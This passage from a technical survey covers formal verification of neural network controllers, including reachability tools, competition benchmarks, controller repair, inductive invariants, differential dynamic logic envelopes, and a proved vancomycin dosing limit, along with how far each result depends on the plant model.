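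Li and colleagues say that the tool scales far better than solvers such as dReal. The tutorial gives no timings for this comparison, but barrier-function tests that Vertovec and colleagues ran with a similar method support the claim. Each bound has gradients with respect to the network's weights, so an engineer can train a controller to improve its own bounds. The training loss is zero on pieces of the region where the bound already proves the property and positive elsewhere, and the procedure splits pieces that stay unproved. The tutorial's only performance figure is for a quadrotor moving in two dimensions, where a model trained this way took a fifth as long to verify as one trained on counterexamples.

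### Tighter limits before a MILP

Bound propagation can also supply the limits l and u that a MILP encoding needs for each unit. Tighter limits speed up the solver but take longer to compute. In *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening*, Sosnin and Tsay (2024) measured this trade-off on networks that imitate a model predictive controller for a linear plant with four state variables and two commands.

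One task was to bound the state in a single random direction after four steps. The solver must handle four copies of the network joined by the plant's equations, so the bounds loosen over many layers. Sosnin and Tsay trained 100 networks, each with six layers of 10 neurons, and gave the solver an hour per network. The table's solving times are averages over the networks that every method solved, and the relaxation gap is the percentage by which the relaxed maximum exceeds the true maximum.

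| How the limits were found | Relaxation gap | Time to find them | Solving time | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 2,217,424% | 0.03 s | 996 s | 76 |
| CROWN, with fixed slopes | 463,992% | 1.4 s | 933 s | 73 |
| α-CROWN, 20 rounds | 8,302% | 65 s | 572 s | 82 |
| Linear programs | 5,016% | 9.4 s | 423 s | 86 |
| Linear programs, stronger encoding | 3,134% | 85 s | 272 s | 96 |
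| MILPs | 40% | 1,126 s | 5.7 s | 100 |

The linear programs bound each unit's input by maximising and minimising it over the relaxed encoding. In theory, α-CROWN reaches the same bounds if it runs until its slopes stop improving. In this test, it took seven times as long and produced looser bounds, since small networks gain little from a graphics card. The stronger encoding divides each unit's weighted sum into four groups, which tightens the relaxation but makes each linear program larger. The MILPs find the exact bounds.

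For one direction, the linear programs with the stronger encoding have the lowest total time, about 357 seconds, while the MILPs take 1,132. Bounding the reachable set with a polyhedron requires solving one problem per face, but every face can use the same limits. On these averages, the MILPs have the lowest total time for four or more faces. They also give the tightest box around the final states without extra computation, which may be enough for a safety argument.

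The benefit depends mostly on the network's depth. For networks with a single layer of 60 neurons, every method solved all 100 problems, and the total time fell only from 63 seconds with interval arithmetic to 47 with the plain linear programs. Sosnin and Tsay also bounded the largest difference between each network and the predictive controller it imitates. For the six-layer networks, exact limits took about 5 seconds to compute and cut the solving time on this problem from 1,238 to 885 seconds. The gain was smaller because most of the difficulty came from encoding the predictive controller, which the limits don't affect.

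### Merging neurons

Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal made the MILP easier by merging groups of neurons in the same layer into single neurons with interval weights. The method takes an interval that covers the original outgoing weights and multiplies it by the number of neurons merged, because the merged neuron replaces the sum of the whole group. For example, if two neurons both output 1 and the next layer adds them with weight 1 each, the result is 2. A merged neuron that outputs 1 would give only 1 with the original weight, but gives 2 once the weight is doubled.

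Merging neurons loosens the bound only slightly when they are similar, but can loosen it greatly when they are not. In the two-unit network, the outgoing weights are 1 and −1, so the merged neuron has an outgoing weight anywhere in [−2, 2]. Its offset can be anywhere in [0, 1], so its output can be as high as 2. The proved range becomes [−4, 4], which is wider than the [−1, 2] from interval arithmetic.

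The MILP encoding for the merged network uses the smallest weights in the lower constraint and the largest in the upper one. This is valid when the weights multiply ReLU outputs, which are never negative, but not always when they multiply the network's inputs. With an input of −1 and a weight in [−2, −1], the constraints require the neuron's output to be at least 2 and at most 1, which is impossible. The encoding therefore excludes a legitimate state and could lead to a false bound. Shifting the inputs before merging, so that none is negative, avoids the problem.

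Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal tested the method on an ACAS Xu network with 300 neurons. Gurobi returned no answer for the original network but did for merged versions with 2 to 32 neurons. Merged versions with more neurons gave tighter bounds but took much longer to solve. The bounds also depended on how the neurons were grouped, and the upper bound varied by a factor of two across 30 random groupings into two neurons. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal left the search for good groupings to later work.

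### Closed-loop tools in competition

The yearly neural network verification competition, VNN-COMP, tests statements about a network alone, while ARCH-COMP covers closed loops. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes twelve benchmarks with 2 to 12 state variables, which five tools attempted on the same hardware. The table gives results for CORA on seven tasks.

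| Task | State variables | Hidden layers × neurons | Time covered | CORA's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 5 s | proved in 3.1 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 1 × 500 | 10 s | proved in 8.1 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 5 s | proved in 30 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 × 64 | 3 s | proved in 3.4 s |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s | proved in 423 s |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s | proved in 2.0 s |
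| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 s | unknown after 100 s |

CORA proved 14 of the 23 instances and found violations in seven. The other two, docking and one of the double pendulum controllers, stayed unknown. One of the 14 proofs, for a cart-pole, covers only a starting box whose sides are each 40% of the required length, so it has less than 3% of the required volume.

The number of state variables and the size of the network are both poor predictors of these results. The two navigation networks are the same size and perform the same task, but one was about 200 times faster to verify because it was trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. Docking has only four state variables, but its starting box is large, with each position coordinate ranging from 70 to 106, and its speed limit leaves almost no margin. The limit is 0.2 plus a small multiple of the spacecraft's distance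 from the target. At the nearest corner of the box, the fastest starting state moves at about 0.396 and the limit is about 0.403, so even a slight overestimate of the speed breaks the proof. CORA's result for docking was still "unknown" in the 2026 competition.

The results also depend on when the controller updates its command. Most of the tools model a controller that holds each command until the next update. One tool, immrax, models a controller that updates continuously, and its results differed from those of the other tools on the single pendulum and attitude control. The two kinds of updating produce different closed loops, so a proof for one doesn't apply to the other.

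Another entrant, CROWN-Reach, uses bound propagation for the network and Taylor models for the plant. This resembles the polynomial method of Dutta and colleagues, but the formula for the command comes from the network's weights instead of a fit to samples. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) runs both computations on a graphics card. General polynomials have too many terms of varying shape to suit this hardware, so the method keeps only linear terms and a few products with time. A set in n variables then takes about n² numbers to store. The sets can be computed fast enough for a robot to use while planning its next moves, and the tests include systems with up to 72 dimensions. The sets cover a short planning horizon and start from a small box around the estimated state.

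### Splitting anywhere in the loop

Most of these tools analyse the network and plant with different methods and pass sets between them, which can lose the link between a state and its command. *Closing the Loop*, from September 2026, presents CLIPPER, an algorithm that puts several steps of the whole loop into one calculation and applies branch and bound to all of it.

The plant's equations need linear bounds like those for a ReLU. CLIPPER places a grid over the inputs of each nonlinear term and stores a lower and an upper value at every grid point, chosen so that linear interpolation between the points encloses the term. To get a lower bound, it picks a slope and lowers a line of that slope until it lies on or below all the stored lower values. For the term x² on [−1, 1], a grid at −1, 0 and 1 could have lower values of 0.75, −0.25 and 0.75. A slope of 0 then gives the bound −0.25, and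 a slope of 1 gives x − 0.25. Every slope gives a valid bound over the whole interval, so CLIPPER can optimise the slope as α-CROWN does.

At any time step, CLIPPER can split an undecided neuron or cut the set of states when a bound is too loose. Earlier tools of this kind cut only the starting set. Cutting at a later step, such as step 15, helps when the starting set is small but the states have spread out by then. To choose among these splits, CLIPPER estimates from gradients how much each would improve the final bound. It starts with one-step boxes and uses the joint calculation only where they fail the safety check.

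The paper's tests use the 2025 competition's tasks, with each plant replaced by an approximation in which the state changes at a constant rate during each time step. The table shows times for the eight tasks whose specifications hold under this approximation. OvertPoly is an earlier tool that encodes the loop as a MILP.

| Task | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA | OvertPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
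| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 s | 60 s | 12 s |
| TORA, ReLU controller | 4 | 20 | 0.7 s | 2.0 s | 562 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79 s | 13 s | 3,941 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 s | no proof | not supported |
| Navigation, first controller | 4 | 30 | 865 s | 265 s | not supported |
| Navigation, second controller | 4 | 30 | 106 s | 7.4 s | not supported |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | no proof | no proof | not supported |
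| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | no proof | no proof | not supported |

*Closing the Loop* counts ten of twelve tasks as solved by CLIPPER and eight by CORA. CLIPPER's ten include four tasks where the specification is false and the tool only had to compute the reachable sets. Counting only proofs, CLIPPER has six and CORA five. CLIPPER's larger advance is over MILP-based tools such as OvertPoly, which it beat by factors of 3.5 to 1,000 on the tasks those tools could handle.

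CORA was faster on the unicycle and navigation tasks, where the vehicle turns. CLIPPER reports each set as a box, so it is subject to the wrapping effect and has to split more often. With the same number of pieces, cutting the states at later steps made the final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller in volume than cutting only the starting set, but took 15 to 25% more time.

Approximating the plant changed some results. In the competition, CORA proved the single pendulum task and two further TORA tasks for the original continuous plants, but *Closing the Loop* lists all three as false for the approximated ones. CORA also proved the quadrotor task for the continuous plant but not for the approximation. A result from either table therefore applies to one model of the plant, and an engineer needs to check which one.

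### Repairing a controller after a failed proof

When a proof fails, blocking the command that leads directly to an unsafe state is often too late. A car, for example, may already be going too fast to stop. Retraining changes the controller everywhere and can introduce new faults. In November 2026, Kresse and colleagues presented ReachECO, an alternative that uses the failed proof to decide which commands to change.

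The method applies to controllers that divide the state space into finitely many cells and give one command in each, much like the rounded ACAS Xu loop that Bak and Tran analysed. The controllers in the tests are circuits of small lookup tables, trained by gradient descent.

1. Compute the reachable sets forwards until some box of states leads to an unsafe state.
2. Look for a different command in that box that avoids the danger.
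3. If there is none, go back one time step and look for a command from which the loop can stay safe for one step longer. Repeat as needed, and record states from which no safe option exists.
4. Choose one command for each cell so that all the repairs found so far work together, staying close to the original controller where possible.
5. Resume the forward computation from the earliest step that the changes affect.

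The fourth step is needed because two repairs may require different commands in the same cell. If no choice satisfies both, the method goes further back in time. Kresse and colleagues prove that the procedure always stops and that any controller it returns is safe in the modelled loop for the period checked. The procedure will find a repair if one exists among the commands it searches, provided the over-approximated sets are tight enough to confirm it.

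The first test was a simplified cruise control task in which the lead car drives at constant speed. The starting set covered about 96% of the states in the tested range from which the car can still avoid a collision. The table compares averages over five controllers. "Losing states" are those from which a collision is unavoidable.

| Method | Given the losing states? | Certified | Time | Share of the controller changed |
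|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | Yes | Yes | 2 s | 8% |
| ReachECO, full braking as the only repair | No | Yes | 19 s | 13% |
| Retraining on failures, lookup-table controller | Yes | Yes | 25 s | 97% |
| Retraining on failures, ReLU controller | Yes | Yes | 1,760 s | 48% |
| Retraining with a safety reward, ReLU controller | No | No | 47 s | 41% |

The ReLU controllers are different networks, so their rows aren't directly comparable. Still, ReachECO changed only 8% of the lookup-table controller, while retraining changed almost all of it to fix the same problem. The repaired controllers also drove better, and their average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861.

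Knowing the losing states greatly reduces searching. On a smaller version of the task, repair took 163 seconds without recording them, 29 seconds when the method recorded them as it went, and 3 seconds when it had the full set from the start.

For spacecraft docking, Kresse and colleagues trained three controllers of their own and certified all of them over a starting region larger than the competition's, following the spacecraft for more than 850 steps until it docked. This took between 15 minutes and just over an hour. One controller needed no changes and another needed them in five cells. The third was safe in only 76% of simulated runs from the starting region, and repairing it meant changing 3,309 cells, less than a thousandth of a percent of the total. The competition's own docking network is still unverified because the method can't repair a tanh or ReLU network in this way. Changing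 one weight in such a network alters the command in many states at once, while a lookup-table circuit can be patched in chosen cells without affecting the others.

In the last test, a car steered around two obstacles. The original controller had no collisions in 1,000 simulated runs, but its reachable sets touched an obstacle after three steps. ReachECO found a certifiable controller in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells, some of which the simulated runs almost never entered. The original controller may cause rare collisions in those cells, or the reachable sets may have been too loose there. Kresse and colleagues can't tell which, but the repaired controller has a proof in either case.

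## 2021 to 2026: guarantees with no time limit

ReachECO's docking proofs cover more than 850 steps, and most closed-loop proofs cover far fewer. A fixed number of steps is enough for a manoeuvre that ends, but a cruise controller has to stay safe for as long as the drive lasts. Computing more steps can't guarantee this, because the drive could always continue past the last step computed.

Induction over control steps can prove safety with no time limit. It uses an inductive invariant, here a set S of states that (1) contains every starting state, (2) can't be left in one control step and (3) contains no unsafe state. Only condition 2 involves the network, and it concerns a single step, so a verifier needs only one copy of the network however long the system runs. Over-approximation doesn't build up across steps, because each step starts from S. A loose bound makes the proof fail only if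 it allows a next state outside S.

However, condition 2 must hold at every state in S, including states the loop never visits, and someone has to find a suitable S. In the earlier loop x⁺ = x + 0.5 − F(x), where F is the two-unit network, the interval [−0.4, 0.4] fails condition 2 because −0.4 leads to −0.5. The larger interval [−0.5, 0.4] passes, because −0.5 leads back to itself and every other state in the interval leads somewhere between −0.5 and −0.1. Shrinking a set that fails can therefore be a mistake. A barrier certificate B also defines such a set, the states where B ≤ 0, but several methods work with the set directly.

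### A command bound between two proofs

In 2023, few tools could check condition 2 for a network of useful size. Network verifiers typically couldn't add a network's input to its output, which even a plant as simple as x + 0.1c requires. SMT solvers could express the whole formula but were slow on the network part. Zhou and Tripakis gave each kind of tool the part it handles well. They inserted a statement between the two parts, called a bridge, that relates the state to the command:

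- **Network proof:** for every state in S, the state and the network's command satisfy the bridge.
- **Plant proof:** from every state, under every command that the bridge allows there, the next state is in S.

Together these imply condition 2, since the network's actual command is one of those the bridge allows. Their counter example had already shown that a bridge about the command alone can be too weak. They therefore build it from pieces of S, each with its own limits on the command, and an algorithm finds the pieces:

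1. Start with S as a single piece.
2. Compute limits on the command over the piece, using the bound-propagation engine inside α,β-CROWN.
3. Ask the SMT solver Z3 whether every state in the piece, under every command within the limits, leads into S. If so, the piece is finished.
4. If not, ask whether every such combination leads outside S. If so, report that S fails condition 2.
5. Otherwise, halve the piece along each state variable and return to step 2 for each part.

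The limits in step 2 hold by construction, so the network proof needs no separate check. For the two-unit loop with S = [−1, 1] and exact limits, the algorithm runs as follows.

| Piece of S | Limits on the command | Next states | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | [0, 1] | [−1.5, 1.5] | split |
| [−1, 0] | [0, 1] | [−1.5, 0.5] | split |
| [0, 1] | 1 only | [−0.5, 0.5] | proved |
| [−1, −0.5] | [0, 0.5] | [−1, 0] | proved |
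| [−0.5, 0] | [0.5, 1] | [−1, 0] | proved |

The plant proof required the command to stay below 0.5 when x is below −0.5, so the algorithm inferred that output invariant without the user specifying it. Gopinath's rules and Liu's boxes were also inferred, but those methods had no plant with which to determine which bounds were useful. Here the user does not choose a slack or a cell width, because the algorithm divides a piece only while the plant proof fails there.

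Zhou and Tripakis tested the method on an object moving in a plane. The network reads the position (x, y) and returns two commands, and each step adds a tenth of each command to the matching coordinate. The object's x must stay between 0.22 and 0.98, and its y between 0.54 and 0.98. The proposed S is a box just inside those limits. The table compares the divided check with giving Z3 all of condition 2, with a one-hour limit.

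| Two hidden layers of | Undivided check | Divided check | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 neurons | 52 s | 0.73 s | 12 |
| 48 neurons | 410 s | 0.52 s | 10 |
| 56 neurons | 1,204 s | 0.42 s | 8 |
| 64 neurons | timed out | 0.76 s | 15 |
| 128 neurons | timed out | 2.21 s (S fails) | 64 |
| 512 neurons | timed out | 3.04 s | 60 |
| 1,024 neurons | timed out | 1.94 s | 38 |

For the network with layers of 128 neurons, the algorithm found states from which the object leaves S. The controller may still be safe, because the object might never reach those states, or it might leave S but stay within the slightly larger safe region.

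A second series of tests added noise by multiplying each move by an unknown factor between 0.5 and 1. Zhou and Tripakis retrained the networks for this plant and proved condition 2 for all nine sizes, in 0.4 to 5.2 seconds. The noise appears only in the plant proof, so it adds no work to bounding the network.

The speedup was measured against a general-purpose solver, on a plant with only two state variables. Each split produces four pieces when there are two variables and would produce 64 if there were six. The engineer also has to propose S, and the algorithm could in principle keep splitting forever, although it finished in every test. More recent versions of α,β-CROWN accept the plant and network as one program, which is how Song and colleagues proved their invariant boxes. A bridge is still useful when the plant includes random choices or logic that a network verifier can't represent.

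### Checking only the faces of a box

When the plant and controller both run in continuous time, there are no separate steps for condition 2 to refer to. *Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2023) uses the fact that a continuous run can leave a box only through its faces. The run stays inside if each variable's rate of change is zero or positive wherever that variable is at its lower limit, and zero or negative wherever it is at its upper limit. A box in n variables has 2n faces, so 2n bounds are enough and the interior needs no check.

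One example is the continuous loop dx/dt = 0.5 − F(x) on the box [−1, 1]. The output range alone is again too crude, so the method encloses the network F between two parallel lines, 0.5x + 0.5 and 0.5x + 1. At x = −1 the command is at most 0.5, so the rate is at least 0. At x = 1 the command is at least 1, so the rate is at most −0.5. Both faces pass the test, so the box is forward invariant. If the bounds on the rates are exact, the test is also complete, meaning that a box that fails it isn't forward invariant.

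The same calculation can find new boxes. Harapanahalli and colleagues move each face of a box at the rate given by its bound. If the starting box passes the test, its faces move inwards, every box along the way is forward invariant, and trajectories from the first box approach the final one. A single simulation with 2n variables produces all of these boxes. With exact bounds in the example, both ends of [−1, 1] move towards the loop's equilibrium at −0.5. They demonstrated the framework on a leader-follower system with eight state variables.

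Many mechanical systems have no forward invariant box under any controller. Suppose the state is a position and a velocity, the command is a force, and the box limits both variables to [−1, 1]. At the corner where both equal 1, the position is rising, and no force can stop that instantly. Requiring the sum of position and velocity to stay in [−1, 1] as well removes this corner and the opposite one. The resulting six-sided region is forward invariant if the controller sets the acceleration to −2 times the position minus 3 times the velocity. When the position is 1, the velocity can't be above 0, so the position isn't rising. When the velocity is 1, the position is between −1 and 0, so the acceleration is at most −1. When the sum is 1, it falls at a rate of 2. By symmetry, the same argument covers the other three sides.

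In *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026) extended the test to any bounded polyhedron and built it into training. They treat each expression that the polyhedron limits, such as the sum above, as an extra variable, which turns the polyhedron into a slice of a box. The training loss penalizes every face whose bound has the wrong sign. Checking the faces is fast enough to do in every round of training, so training can stop once they all pass.

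Harapanahalli and Coogan first tested their method on a segway with three state variables. After 139 seconds of setup, training took 11 seconds and produced a controller with a proved region. FI-ODE, a competing method that checks samples along the region's boundary, took 2,758 seconds, but its region had about a hundred times the volume. Harapanahalli and Coogan suspect this is because FI-ODE adapts its region during training, whereas they fix the shape beforehand.

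The other test was a platoon of vehicles that share one network. Training took 7 seconds for 4 vehicles and about 17 minutes for 28, which have 56 state variables in total. A method that samples the boundary would need exponentially more points as the number of variables grows. The number of faces here grows only in proportion to the number of variables, because the region limits each vehicle's position and velocity separately. A plant whose safe region ties many variables together might need far more faces.

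### Which states any controller could keep safe

If no one can find a suitable S for a controller, either the controller is inadequate or the plant can't stay safe with any controller when it starts in those states. The maximal controlled invariant set distinguishes these two cases. It is the largest set in which every state has some permitted command that keeps the next state in the set.

Suppose the next state is 2x + 0.5 − c, where x is the current state and the command c can be anything in [0, 1], and the state must stay in [−1, 1]. The plant doubles the state's distance from 0, and the best command then reduces it by up to 0.5. From x = 0.9 the next state is at least 1.3, so 0.9 can't belong to the set. Removing all such states leaves [−0.75, 0.75]. From some of these states, every command leads outside the interval, so a second round of removal leaves [−0.625, 0.625]. A third leaves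 [−0.5625, 0.5625], and with further rounds the intervals approach [−0.5, 0.5].

Ye, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems*, applied this kind of removal to boxes of states. For each box, they need one command that keeps every state in it inside the remaining set, but there are infinitely many to try. They use linear bounds to enclose the next states in a second box, whose edges move in proportion to the command. Whether this second box fits inside the remaining set can change only when one of its edges crosses an edge of that set. These crossings divide the commands into finitely many groups, so they need to test only one command from each group.

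Their method returns three kinds of region: states that some controller can certainly keep safe, states that no controller can keep safe, and states it couldn't classify. The user chooses the smallest box width. In a lane-keeping example with steering limited to 5 degrees either way, computing the safe region took 0.35 seconds with 32 divisions per axis and 3.8 seconds with 1,024. An example with two commands for an agent moving through a turbulent flow took 80 seconds with 1,024 divisions and 34 minutes with 4,096. Finer divisions left fewer states unclassified. The neural networks in both examples were part of the plant model, not the controller.

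### VerSAILLE: checking a network against a proved envelope

The controlled invariant set also determines which commands are safe. In the example, the next state stays in [−0.5, 0.5] exactly when

2x ≤ c ≤ 2x + 1.

A rule like this is a control envelope, and any controller that follows it keeps the state in the set forever. The two-unit network breaks the rule at every x from −0.5 up to 0, where it returns x + 1. From x = −0.1 the state goes to −0.6 and then to −1.1.

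Control theorists have already worked out envelopes for many plants. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer presented VerSAILLE, a method for reusing their proofs. Differential dynamic logic describes programs that mix discrete decisions with motion under differential equations. Engineers can prove statements in it with the theorem prover KeYmaera X. VerSAILLE works in four steps:

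1. Prove in this logic that every controller that follows the envelope keeps the plant safe forever, using an inductive invariant S.
2. Convert the envelope automatically into a formula about the current state and the new command.
3. Prove with a network verifier that the network's command satisfies the formula at every state in S.
4. Conclude, by a general theorem, that the plant is safe forever with this network as its controller.

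Step 3 checks an output invariant whose limits depend on the state. The network verifier doesn't have to handle differential equations, because step 1 already covers the plant's motion, including the time between decisions. After retraining the network, the engineer repeats only step 3.

For cruise control behind a car at constant speed, let p be the gap and v its rate of change, which is negative while the gap is closing. The car can brake at a rate B, and the controller acts at least every T seconds. The invariant S requires p > 0 and p ≥ v²/(2B), so the gap always covers the braking distance. The envelope always allows full braking. It allows the car to hold its relative speed only if

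p + Tv > v²/(2B),

which means that the gap will still cover the braking distance at the next decision. With B = 100 and T = 0.1, a car closing at 10 needs a braking distance of 0.5. At a gap of 2 it may hold its speed, since the gap will be 1 at the next decision. At a gap of 1 it has to slow down. The envelope also permits other accelerations under a similar but longer condition.

These conditions contain squares and many combinations of "and" and "or", while most network verifiers accept only linear constraints in a fixed format. Teuber and colleagues therefore built a tool called N³V, which encloses each curve between straight pieces and sends the resulting linear queries to an existing verifier. The network is linear throughout any region where the verifier reports a violation, so an SMT solver can check the original condition there with only the network's inputs as variables. N³V discards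 violations that the solver does not confirm. For ReLU networks in exact arithmetic, the procedure is sound and complete.

N³V showed that the commands of a cruise controller with four layers of 64 neurons broke the envelope's rules at about 3% of inputs. A simulation started in one of the regions where this happened ended in a crash. The controller was then retrained, with about 13% of the training runs starting inside the regions N³V had found. After two rounds of retraining, N³V proved the new network safe for unlimited time, except when the gap was below 0.08 and the relative speed was close to zero. An emergency brake can cover those cases.

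The user chooses how finely N³V encloses the curves. Because the procedure is complete, this setting affects only the running time, and finer enclosures weren't reliably faster.

| Enclosure of the curves | Original network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 228 s | 277 s |
| Coarsest | 87 s | 124 s |
| Medium | 300 s | 70 s |
| Finest | 139 s | 102 s |

On the same task, the solver dReal gave no answer within 12 hours. On a region containing 0.009% of the states, NNV took 711 seconds to prove safety for a tenth of a second of the plant's motion, and JuliaReach, CORA and POLAR proved nothing. The comparison somewhat favors VerSAILLE because the other tools must work out the plant's motion themselves, whereas N³V starts from a finished proof about it. The running times also exclude the human work behind that proof.

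### Collision avoidance and highway driving

Teuber and colleagues also checked networks for a vertical version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system. Each network has six hidden layers of 45 neurons and advises the pilot to climb, descend, or avoid climbing or descending. The envelope came from an earlier proof about the system. The checks covered all intruders in level flight within the networks' input range, with a separate case for each previous advisory.

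| Previous advisory | Result | Time | Regions with violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 21 min | none |
| Do not descend | safe | 17 min | none |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.5 h | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.2 h | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.1 h | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.9 h | 11,323 |
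| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 3.7 h | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.5 h | 7,846 |

In one of the failures, the pilot is already climbing on the system's advice when the network switches the advice to a descent, and a near collision follows six seconds later. The table gives the time taken to list every violation; the first violation turned up within 84 minutes in each unsafe case.

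The two positive results do not cover the advisory "clear of conflict". When Teuber and colleagues allowed the intruder to climb or descend, they found violations in those two cases too. Completeness mattered in the first case because the straight-line enclosures alone produced false alarms, which only the exact check removed.

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) applied the method to single-lane highway driving. The car ahead may now speed up or brake freely within physical limits. The controlled car's reaction time can vary up to a maximum T, and its braking strength can vary down to a guaranteed minimum. The envelope compares where the two cars would stop if the car ahead braked as hard as physically possible and the controlled car braked at its guaranteed minimum. If both drive at 30 metres per second and these braking rates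 are 8 and 5 metres per second squared, the car ahead stops after 56 metres and the controlled car after 90. The gap must therefore exceed 34 metres, plus a car's length and an allowance for the time until the next decision.

They proved this envelope safe for any values of the constants, then trained a network that chooses between braking, coasting and accelerating. The proof attempt failed after 3.6 hours, and the violations led to 538 crashes in the simulator's default setting and 3,593 in a setting with braking. A revised network also failed, with 4,852 and 8,713 crashes in the same two settings. These are counts of the crashes found, not crash rates, so they don't show which network would crash more often on the road.

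The proved envelope is useful even when the network fails, because the same formula can act as a runtime shield that picks the network's highest-scoring action among those the envelope allows.

### From a dose limit to safety for the whole treatment

The antibiotic vancomycin can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood gets too high, and fails to cure the infection if the concentration stays too low. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) trained a network to choose a dose every 12 hours from the drug's current concentration and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. They proved that the concentration never exceeds a safe limit, however many doses the patient receives.

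Their model treats the body as one well-mixed volume. After a dose, the concentration it adds rises to a peak and then falls, and doubling the dose doubles the whole curve. Let k be the peak that one unit of the drug adds, c the current concentration and L the limit. The property to prove about the network is

dose ≤ (L − c)/k for every c from 0 to L.

If L = 20, c = 12 and k = 0.5, the largest allowed dose is 16 units, which adds at most 8.

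Induction over doses completes the proof, provided the doses are far enough apart for each to pass its peak before the next one. What remains of the earlier doses can then only fall, and the new dose adds at most L − c, so the total never exceeds L. The concentration is therefore at most L at the next decision, and the same argument applies again.

The constants that determine k involve exponentials, which a network verifier can't handle, but k itself is a fixed number for a given patient, so the condition on the network is linear. Sirman and colleagues write this condition once in a language called Vehicle, which passes it to the verifier Marabou and to the proof assistant Rocq, where they carry out the induction. Using one source avoids the common danger that the verifier proves a slightly different statement from the one used in the safety proof. However, Rocq accepts Marabou's result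 as an axiom, so an error in Marabou would undermine the proof.

The proof covers only overdosing, so a controller that never gave any drug would pass. The dose also depends on temperature and white cell count, so the network proof has to hold for every value those readings might take during treatment. Sirman and colleagues instead fix both at their initial values in the proof, arguing that later changes don't matter because the property is only about concentration.

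### How much rests on the plant model

All these results are proved for equations that model the plant, so if the real plant behaves differently, the induction can fail at its first step. This is a bigger problem for guarantees with no time limit, because the model must stay accurate indefinitely rather than for, say, five seconds.

The usual way to account for differences between the model and the real plant is to prove the result for a family of plants, with stated limits on how far the real one may differ from the model. Methods vary widely in how much difference they allow.

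| Proof | When the controller acts | What may vary |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Tripakis, noisy maze | at fixed steps | each move, from half to full strength |
| Harapanahalli and Coogan, segway | continuously | each of 11 plant constants, by 2% either way |
| Harapanahalli and Coogan, platoon | continuously | each vehicle's acceleration, by 10% either way |
| Prebet and colleagues, highway | at least every T seconds | reaction time, brake force, the other car's acceleration |
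| Sirman and colleagues, dosing | at fixed intervals | nothing, once the patient's constants are set |
| Ye and colleagues, both examples | at fixed steps | nothing |

The two-unit loop illustrates the effect of such a limit. With an unknown disturbance w added, the next state is x⁺ = x + 0.5 − F(x) + w. Without w, every state in [−1, 1] leads into [−0.5, 0.5], so [−1, 1] remains forward invariant for any w up to 0.5 in size. If w can reach 0.6, no bounded interval is forward invariant, because repeated disturbances of that size raise any positive state by 0.1 at every step. The 0.5 margin is for everything the model leaves out, including rounding in the deployed controller.

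The 2023 interval method makes a separate allowance for measurement errors by bounding the command over a slightly larger box that contains every reading the network might receive. With exact bounds on [−1, 1], the guarantee for the continuous loop dx/dt = 0.5 − F(x) holds as long as the sizes of the measurement error and the disturbance add up to at most 0.5.

If a proof has no such margin, a small modelling error can invalidate its guarantee. In the dosing example, a patient whose true peak is 10% higher than the model predicts would reach 20.8 after the largest allowed dose, above the limit of 20. Sirman and colleagues acknowledge that more accurate models of vancomycin exist and say they chose a simple one to keep the proof manageable. Ye and colleagues leave uncertainty in the plant to future work, which matters for their lane-keeping result because its plant is a network trained to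 imitate a standard vehicle model.

Proving safety under a disturbance limit is also more demanding than testing in simulation with random disturbances. Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer an airship around obstacles in gusty wind, and it didn't crash in 30,000 simulated steps. N³V then found potentially unsafe commands across large parts of the input space. The simulator drew gusts at random, so the harmful sequences almost never occurred. A proof has to cover every sequence of gusts within the limit, which is the right standard if real gusts can persist in one direction.

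But no margin helps when the model is wrong about what a command does. In the highway study's written specification, the "brake" action slows the car, but in the simulator's supplied configuration it only lowers a target speed. If the car is travelling at 10 and its target is 20, "brake" sets the target to 15, so the car accelerates. Prebet and colleagues found this by examining the simulator by hand, and trained new networks with direct control of the brakes.

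A monitor can compare the plant's actual motion with the model and raise an alarm when they disagree. In early tests on the highway simulator, they disagreed so often that the shield, which should act only while the model holds, would have been off in most states. Prebet and colleagues relaxed the monitor to check only whether the current state lies in the invariant set. This keeps the shield working, but the monitor no longer detects when the car moves in a way the proof doesn't cover.

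## 2020 to 2026: from proofs about real numbers to the deployed controller

Most of the proofs described so far treat the network as a function of exact real numbers, but the deployed controller and the verifier both compute with rounded numbers. Rounding in either can make a reported guarantee false, even when the plant model is right.

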